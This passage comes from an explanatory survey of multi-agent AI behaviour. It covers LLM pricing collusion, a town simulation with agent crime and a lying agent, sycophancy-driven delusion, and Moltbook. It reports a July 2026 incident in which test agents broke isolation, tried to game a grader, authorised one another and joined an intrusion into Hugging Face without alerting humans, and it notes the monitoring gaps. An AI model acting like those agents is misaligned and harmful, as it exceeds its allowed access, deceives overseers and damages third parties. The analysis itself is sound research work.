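| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. When another agent's entry was visible, some agent read it in 493 of 501 runs.

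The researchers then gave each agent a private store that looked identical. The number of runs in which both agents were right fell from 49 of 50 to zero, and from 47 of 50 to zero in a second version that a colleague had built independently. By this test, the agents' joint success was emergent.

Timing mattered as well. The prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that clause, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents still looked at the store once, but before their partners had written anything. When the researchers put the partner's value there in advance, all four models they tested retrieved it.

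None of this shows that the agents meant to communicate. An agent could easily have mistaken another agent's entry for its own earlier work, since the prompt presented the store as belonging to that agent. Some reads were accidental, for example when two agents with unrelated problems saved their answers under the same name. When the tasks and prompts were worded differently, both GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. But a shared store can be a channel between agents even if nobody intended it as one, as with the package store that agents used in July 2026.

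### Why matching a rival can keep prices high

A price is also a trace that competitors can read. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms that set prices using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. Each program saw both firms' last prices and chose one of 15 prices for the next period. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. Their prices still settled well above the competitive level, at which neither firm could increase its profit in a single period by changing only its own price.

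A small example shows how high prices can last without an agreement. It uses the type of demand formula in Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Each unit costs a seller 1 to make. A seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $r$ sells $13 - 2p + r$ units. The competitive price is then 5, while the sellers' combined profit is highest if both charge 7. If they choose only between these two prices, a seller's profit per period is:

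| | Rival charges 7 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 7 | 36 | 24 |
| Seller charges 5 | 40 | 32 |

In a single period, charging 5 earns more whatever the rival does. Now suppose the two meet repeatedly, both start at 7, and the rival always copies the seller's previous price. If the seller cuts to 5 and stays there, it earns 40 once and then 32 in every later period, compared with 36 if it had not cut. It gains 4 once and loses 4 in each period after that. Let $\delta$ be the value the seller places on a unit of profit one period later. The cut pays only if

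$$4 > 4(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) = \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which requires $\delta < 0.5$. A seller could also cut for one period and then return to 7, but it would earn 24 instead of 36 while the rival copied the cut, so this pays only if $\delta$ is below one third. A reasonably patient seller therefore keeps its price at 7. If the rival charged 7 regardless, cutting would pay in every period. The high price lasts because each seller's price today affects the price it will face tomorrow.

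### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, the agents saw prices from up to 100 past periods and their own earlier notes. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding competition. The researchers ran the market for 300 periods at a time, 21 times with each of two prompts.

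Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts. One prompt repeated the importance of profit and led to combined profits close to those of a monopoly. The other mentioned that lowering a price usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices. GPT-4 could already state this fact when asked, so the difference came from mentioning it in the prompt. The main findings also held with GPT-5.2.

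Fish and colleagues also tested whether plans to avoid a price war affect prices. They returned a market to an earlier moment and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is evidence that such plans affect prices, but they are probably only part of the explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

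Keppo and colleagues varied the market in which agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices. Two agents told to pursue long-run profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 7% when one of them had less access to its competitor's past prices, so hiding part of the trace weakened the coordination. Two agents that pursued only immediate profit priced competitively, as the worked example would predict, and one agent of each kind produced prices 10% above the competitive level. Prices were 36% above it with three long-run agents, but only 11% with four and 3% with five.

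Language models can also divide a market without communicating, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where two firms sold two products. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that each firm withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply.

### Are sellers deterred by punishment?

Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices in their experiment to a threat the programs had learned. When they forced one program to cut its price for one period, its rival also cut, and then both prices recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern in nearly all of them. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase. A threat meant to protect high prices would not normally be carried out in response to a price increase.

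They then stopped the programs from learning and calculated the most profitable way to depart from the high price. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best departure raised profit by 17.5% on average. High prices therefore persisted because the programs had not discovered the better strategy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched programs from different pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so the coordination within each pair did not carry over to new partners. In Calvano and colleagues' version of this test, the programs could keep learning, but they needed tens of thousands of periods to coordinate again.

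High prices alone are poor evidence of a threat of punishment, but these results don't rule out deterrence in other systems. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer learning algorithm and found cooperation supported by rewards and punishments. However, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough alternatives did not collude at all.

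The evidence on whether language models retaliate against price cuts is also divided. Fish and colleagues found that their agents responded to a rival's price cut with lower prices over several periods. Lee found little retaliation once prices had settled. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. Prices in Lee's markets may have stayed high mainly because the agents stopped experimenting.

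### Markets that mix models

Lee used markets with four sellers, each operated by a cheap model from one of four companies with its reasoning set to the minimum. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The profit index in the table is 0 at the competitive level (a price of 1.33) and 1 at the monopoly level (a price of 2.05).

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
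| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers' profits were low because their prices mostly drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because of competition. Two GPT sellers were also enough to prevent most markets from reaching a stable price. Markets without GPT reached one in at least 14 of 20 runs, compared with no more than five for markets with it.

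Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and markets with only Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices. But in mixed markets, Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less than Gemini sellers and earned more. The market with one seller of each model was less profitable than the average of the four single-model markets (0.02 compared with 0.40). This difference was significant before correction for the number of combinations tested (p = 0.017) but not after (p = 0.117), so the effect of mixing models remains uncertain.

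Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where margins in local markets with two firms rose after both had adopted such software, but not when only one had.

### A town where agents can die

Some simulations place agents in a whole society. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a virtual town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and ran five versions of it for 15 days with ten agents in each. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. They started with three credits and could earn more by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on grants. They could also write articles and pass laws by a 70% vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but agents were still able to steal credits, punch each other and burn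 down buildings.

Four of the towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The crime totals below, except those for Claude's town, come from the company's statement, as quoted by IFLScience.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 2 |
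| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The paper's breakdown for the mixed town adds up to only 237 crimes. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general outcome was consistent but the numbers varied.

Claude agents committed no crimes, but they were not always honest. In 18 confirmed cases, more than in any other town, one of them asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none.

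Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes the crimes as a response to the struggle to stay alive, but the details give little support for this. GPT-5 mini agents died after committing almost no crimes. Theft, the crime that could directly pay for energy, accounted for only 24 of the 237 crimes listed for the mixed town. The rest were punches and arson.

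The prompt may also explain some of the violence. Each agent had to maintain its "influence" as well as its energy, and the prompt suggested that it could "assert social dominance through physical interactions", including punching. But the next sentence said that physical violence was criminal. The prompt also told agents to favour action over talk, and some roles encouraged conflict. The "conflict mediator", for instance, was supposed to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontations.

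The single-model towns all used the same instructions, so the prompt cannot explain the differences between them. The roles did not have predictable effects either. In the mixed town, the Gemini agent playing the conflict mediator committed three crimes, while two other Gemini agents committed 216. The models evidently resolved the conflicting instructions differently.

The experiment shows much less about scarcity, because every town had the same rules for energy and credits. To measure the effect of scarcity, researchers would need to run the same models with plentiful energy. They could test the effect of the prompt in a separate run without the sentence about dominance.

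Akkil and colleagues also argue that agents adapt to the society around them. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and they held only three of the ten roles. Crime there also levelled off after a steep rise, which Akkil and colleagues suggest may reflect restraint among the agents. A simpler possibility is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes, since the company says crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

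### Changing the rules of a market

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, varied the rules by which agents formed pairs, as when workers look for jobs or pupils for school places. In some markets the agents negotiated freely, while in others they ranked their preferences and a central procedure chose the pairs. The central procedures generally produced matches that were more efficient and more stable, meaning that there were fewer cases of two agents preferring each other to their assigned partners.

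The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But a procedure that guarantees nobody can gain by lying did not always produce more truthful reports than one without that guarantee. Designers of markets for such agents therefore have to test how the agents respond to the rules, even when theory has established what a rational participant would do.

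## How do people and agents change one another's behaviour?

In the compiler project, the loop between Carlini and his agents corrected errors. But an agent's output can also change what a person believes, wants and can do unaided, and those changes affect the person's next instructions.

Suppose someone suspects that a colleague is avoiding her. She asks a chatbot why he might be doing this, and it lists five plausible reasons. The list makes her more confident, so she asks how to confront him, and the chatbot gives advice that assumes he is avoiding her. Her suspicion shaped both her questions and the chatbot's answers, but she treated the answers as independent support. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. It can turn a conversation into an amplifying loop, in which each answer strengthens the user's original belief. A chatbot that questioned her assumption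 would damp this loop.

### Learning from a biased machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on such loops with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers then answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

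The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", its own answers had the same tilt. When they trained it on random answers with that tilt, it classified every set as "more sad", because always giving the more common answer is the best strategy when nothing else helps to predict the answer.

A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets each. After each judgement they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first judgements, made before they saw its answer, had been "more sad" 49.9% of the time at baseline. This rose to an average of 56.3% (an effect of 0.84 standard deviations) and reached 61.4% in the last block. Three other groups saw answers from people, or saw answers with a false label:

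| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" judgements | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

The network's answers were more biased than people's, so participants had more bias to learn. Participants also deferred more often when they thought they were dealing with an AI.

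The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were equally strong by Glickman and Sharot's measures, but participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

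In a third experiment, 100 people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after seeing images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. 85% of the images showed white men. The participants picked white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

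These experiments test each step of a loop but do not run the whole loop repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the final group's answers, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. They also did not establish how long the learned bias lasts.

### A model of the sycophancy loop

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether even a perfectly rational user could be drawn into a false belief. Their simulated user starts undecided about a claim, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and weighs evidence by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct method. In each round, the user states one of the two possible views, choosing each with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence, each pointing to the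 truth with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot reports one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the view the user just stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of a view by $(3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5$ after each report in its favour. If reports supporting the false view outnumber the others by $n$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{false view})}{P(\text{true view})} = 1.5^n$$

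The user's confidence in the false view is 60% after one such report, 88% after five and over 99% after twelve. Each report also makes the user more likely to voice that view again and so to receive more support for it.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. Even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became this sure than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, did less harm, so the feedback between user and chatbot added to the harm done by the false statements.

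Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to show. With the numbers above, only 40% of the evidence favours the false view, but a chatbot choosing between two true items has at least one that favours it in $1 - (3/5)^2 = 64\%$ of rounds. A user who voices the false view therefore sees true facts that mostly support it.

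Warning users also helped only partly. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how much, were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot when up to half of the replies they received were sycophantic. When the share was higher, they noticed the pattern and discounted what they read. A chatbot that selected which true facts to present misled these users more than one that invented facts, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

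Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist being misled. That limit holds only for someone with no other source of information. Real users can also ask a doctor or a friend, which the simulation leaves out. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can mislead a careful user, but its percentages are not estimates of how often this happens.

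### What chat logs and case reports show

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from chats between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. The chatbot was almost always GPT-4o in the chats where the researchers knew the model. They used another language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as doing so. The researchers then estimated how much each message that endorsed a delusion raised the chance of another, and how quickly the effect faded.

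| Pathway | Immediate strength | Half-life (turns) | Average influence over the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, and an increase of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion. People strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest influence overall, as one would expect of a model that reads its past answers as context and tends to stay consistent with them. A model that never starts a delusion could therefore still prolong one. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply.

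The equations fit the data much worse when they left out the chatbot's influence on the person. This supports a two-way loop but does not prove one, because a worsening illness could also make both sides' messages more delusional. Deliberately inducing delusions to test this would be unethical.

In the conversations studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by telling someone that an idea was worth billions. Newer models may behave better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, raters noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and escalated delusions, while GPT-5 more often calmed the user but sometimes still entertained the delusions.

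None of this establishes how common such spirals are. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 first- and second-hand reports of harm and rated delusions as present in 102. Both collections depend on people choosing to report harm, and neither includes a count of unaffected users, so a rate can't be calculated from them.

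Sycophantic answers can also have milder effects that do not involve delusion. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 finding by Cheng and colleagues that such answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but more trusting of the AI and more dependent on it.

### Joint gains

A person and an AI can also correct each other. Riedl and Rosas analyse a study by Riedl and Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and with an AI. Even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, people did significantly better with it than without it. They went from a wrong answer to a right one on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest. People's skill at reasoning about what others think predicted how well they did with the AI, but not how well they did alone.

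Riedl and Rosas conclude that the pairs had synergy, since neither partner alone could account for the gain. The AI may already have had the knowledge but produced it only when asked a better question. The pair would still have achieved the gain jointly, but it could disappear with a model that needs less prompting. The evidence also suggests that only the people adapted to their partners, so the gains depended on what each person had learned about using an AI.

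AI can help individuals while making the group's ideas less varied. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites a brainstorming study in which 94% of toy designs made with AI help overlapped in concept, compared with none of those that people made unaided. It also cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues with 879 people. AI-only networks started out creative but became less varied over time, while mixed networks of people and AI stayed creative and had the most variety.

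### Preferences and dependence

Recommendation systems create a slower feedback loop that runs through training. A music service learns from what people play, recommends similar songs, and then learns from the plays those recommendations caused. Over many cycles, both the model and the listeners' tastes can change, a process known as human–AI coevolution.

A recommendation service's effect on a listener's taste is hard to measure because the listener's history no longer shows what they would have chosen without the recommendations. If a service recommends jazz to someone for a year and that person now plays mostly jazz, the service may have reflected an existing taste or created a new one. The service could test this by giving some users random recommendations and comparing how their choices develop with those of other users. Sycophancy has a similar origin, because users tend to rate agreeable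 answers highly and developers train models on those ratings.

An agent can also change its user while doing exactly what the user wants. Mitelut and colleagues called this problem agency loss in 2024. As Miehling and colleagues summarise it, an AI system that correctly infers and follows a person's intentions can still make that person more predictable and more dependent. Someone who lets an agent answer all her letters, for example, may be satisfied with every letter yet gradually lose the habit of deciding what to say. Satisfaction ratings would not detect this change. A better test would measure what she can do, and which options she considers, when the agent is unavailable. Cheng and colleagues' finding on dependence offers some support for this idea, but it concerns flattering answers rather than agents that carry out instructions well.

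### Who decides what the instructions leave out?

Nobody can write instructions for every case. If someone asks an agent to book a trip for under $1,000 and the only affordable ticket is non-refundable, either the person or the agent has to decide whether to take the risk. Contracts also leave some cases open, and economists call the right to decide those cases a residual control right.

Miehling and colleagues suggest dividing decisions between people and agents. Agents would make decisions that are urgent and local, need heavy computation, follow a routine with limited risk, or depend on information that only the agent has. People would decide long-term strategy, new tasks that call for value judgements, and anything with serious or irreversible risks. An uncertain agent would hand the decision to a person early enough for them to understand it. No experiments support this proposal, and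 it relies on the agent to recognise when a case is unusual.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 1,000 automated decisions has an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Decisions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer file, then to connect a project to an outside service, and later to send the project's error reports to that service. A manager could sensibly approve each request, but the error reports might now contain customer data. To catch this, the manager would have to review the requests together. Miehling and colleagues leave open how to reliably detect harm that builds up this way.

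A person's approval of an agent's work is also not an independent check if the agent has influenced that person's judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, labelling human answers as an AI's nearly tripled how often participants deferred to them. Managers who review an agent's work may be more sceptical than these participants, who were judging faces, but that needs testing.

### How much of Moltbook was human steering?

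Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Many observers took this as emergent behaviour among machines.

People could shape agents' behaviour on Moltbook in several ways. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and could also prompt the agent at any time. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that journalists found a security flaw that let people post directly as any agent. The platform also suggested topics, including how an agent had helped "your human", and agents' frequent talk of "my human" echoed that wording.

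Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate human prompting from independent activity. OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents, wakes them at regular intervals, while people can prompt them at any time. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classifies as human-influenced. None of six widely reported phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

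These percentages are unreliable. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, its score is $\sqrt{1-p}$, so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An interruption has a larger effect. An agent with 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap (the length of a platform shutdown, according to Li) would score above 1.4 if the shutdown counted as a gap. The opposite error is also possible, because an agent that posts an owner's advertisements on a strict schedule would count as autonomous.

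Li tests the method mainly against that shutdown, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and Li infers that people returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% over the first few days and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which contradicts the earlier inference.

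Stronger evidence of human control comes from four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Agents also had little conversation through which they could have developed a shared culture. 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and only about 1% of the links between agents ran both ways. Agents could still have copied posts they read, but the famous examples are poor evidence that a religion or a hostile ideology arose from interaction among agents.

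Owners also influenced agents without dictating their posts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Of the agents, 34.6% had revealed personal information about their owners, such as their jobs, health or finances, and those that most resembled their owners were slightly more likely to do so.

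Luo and colleagues argue that much of the resemblance between agents and their owners comes from everyday use, in which an agent accumulates its owner's files and conversations. They point out that agents without a public biography also resemble their owners, but these agents may still have detailed private configuration files, which the researchers could not see. The researchers also claim to rule out influence from agent to owner because the tweets came first. However, they collected each owner's latest tweets, some of which could date from after the agent started posting.

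The longest study, by Lai and colleagues, suggests that people helped to keep Moltbook varied. It covered 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months. Among 30,076 regularly active agents, individual agents' output became less diverse over the weeks and agents became slightly more similar to one another, but a minority stayed original. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, the owners of original agents tended to value originality, supply distinctive material from their own lives and change that material when the output became repetitive. Owners of more typical agents also noticed the repetition but cared less about it. How often owners intervened did not distinguish the two groups.

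These owners acted as a damping link. Communities with more original agents also had more varied output from everyone else, which may mean that the benefit spread from agent to agent. But original agents may have joined communities that were already lively, and owners who enjoy novelty may differ in other ways. Researchers could test whether the new material itself keeps agents original by randomly assigning some owners to supply it and others to leave their agents alone.

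## What has happened when all three interfaces were open at once?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People had set the tasks and limits, shared infrastructure connected the agents, and the agents organised one another. Nobody planned this as an experiment, so investigators have had to work out from the records what each interface contributed.

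Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning agents wrote before acting. The other is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report.

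### From a request for help to an organisation

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Its developers intended every task to be solvable this way, but they estimate that 30–40% are not. All the agents installed software from the same internal package store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. The isolation failed, and agents used the store to leave messages for one another.

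On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Questions and requests were common at first, but agents soon used most of their messages to share findings.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate made up about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Its share of assignments later fell as other agents also began coordinating.

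The agents also developed rules for shared resources, with labels such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner". In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it stopped responding. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead.

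Some conventions took several attempts to catch on. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever used it. Another agent apparently had the same idea independently a few hours later. It received its first reply after about five hours, and after about eight hours a third agent explicitly copied the "new convention". Later, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began using digital signatures. They signed 429 messages, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

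Agents also took risks for one another. Some tried to find out what happened after an agent submitted its answer, which no agent could observe because submitting ended its run. An agent about to finish could arrange for information to reach those still running, but this might spoil its own result. Other experiments could leave an agent unable to complete its task. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and some recruiters put considerable pressure on them. One agent with a large remaining budget concluded "Sacrifice rational" after considering that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

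As that reasoning suggests, some of these sacrifices were small, because the agents making them thought they had already failed. But the agent that had first proposed the end-of-run experiments prepared one and then cancelled it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

Much of this work rested on a mistaken belief about grading. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had. The feedback that would have corrected the mistake came only after an agent's run had ended, and meanwhile new agents picked up the false belief from the board.

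### Joining the intrusion

The intrusion began as one of several projects for getting past the imagined grader. Early on 11 July, it involved about 20% of the agents on the board. Participation rose quickly after one agent reported an initial success. When the attack started, 533 agents had spent four hours or more on the board. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of them took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

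Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the labels in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
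| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. No agent alerted a human, and the researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

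Agents sometimes asked one another for permission instead of asking a person. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators could not establish why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

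### Which explanation fits?

The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for help. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Part of this difference may be due to agents with solvable tasks finishing sooner and having less time to discover the board. But such a large ratio is hard to explain if the tasks did not matter.

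The models' persistence mattered too. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model, and most of the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Training had prepared the research model for this behaviour. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package store, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common over one of the runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of legitimate training in teamwork and that further training reinforced it.

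OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages. Agents started communicating again within a day of the test's restart, and then set up a second board without knowing about the first. They could not have learned to do this from the erased messages, so the tendency probably came from their weights, though any capable model might have had the same idea in that environment. If training was responsible, there was also a slower feedback loop, in which agents' behaviour in one run changed the model that acted in later runs.

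Most of the communication needed a shared store. Closing this particular channel might only have delayed the communication, because the agents also found other ways to use the store for messages and exchanged some files through outside services.

The effect of peers is harder to isolate. The "GO" message changed at least one agent's decision, and laboratory experiments on copied cheating make a wider effect plausible. But the figure of over 90% describes a selected group, because most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board, and those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat. Will Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes this point in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written before the independent findings appeared. He suggests that peers may have helped agents justify what they were already doing.

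*The Hugging Face cascade* explains the rapid rise with a threshold model, in which each agent joins once enough others have done so. In its simulations, participation rises from 20% to 90% in about 20 minutes when agents have identical thresholds, and in about 13 hours when their thresholds vary widely. The real rise took about ten hours, which fits a population with mixed thresholds. However, the comparison uses only two data points, and there is no evidence that agents could see how many others had joined. Each technical advance posted on the board also made the attack look more promising, which could have produced the same rise even if no agent cared how many others had joined.

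It is also unclear why agents helped one another. *When models identify as a swarm* contrasts two possible explanations, a shared identity and the hope of receiving help in return. Wijk and colleagues found little explicit trading and no clear free-riding, which counts against strict reciprocity. But a general way past the grader would have benefited nearly every agent, so an agent could also have contributed to it for selfish reasons.

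People could have interrupted the process several times. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant the board was. OpenAI began stopping the test only on 19 July, after another alert. Its software for monitoring agents' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

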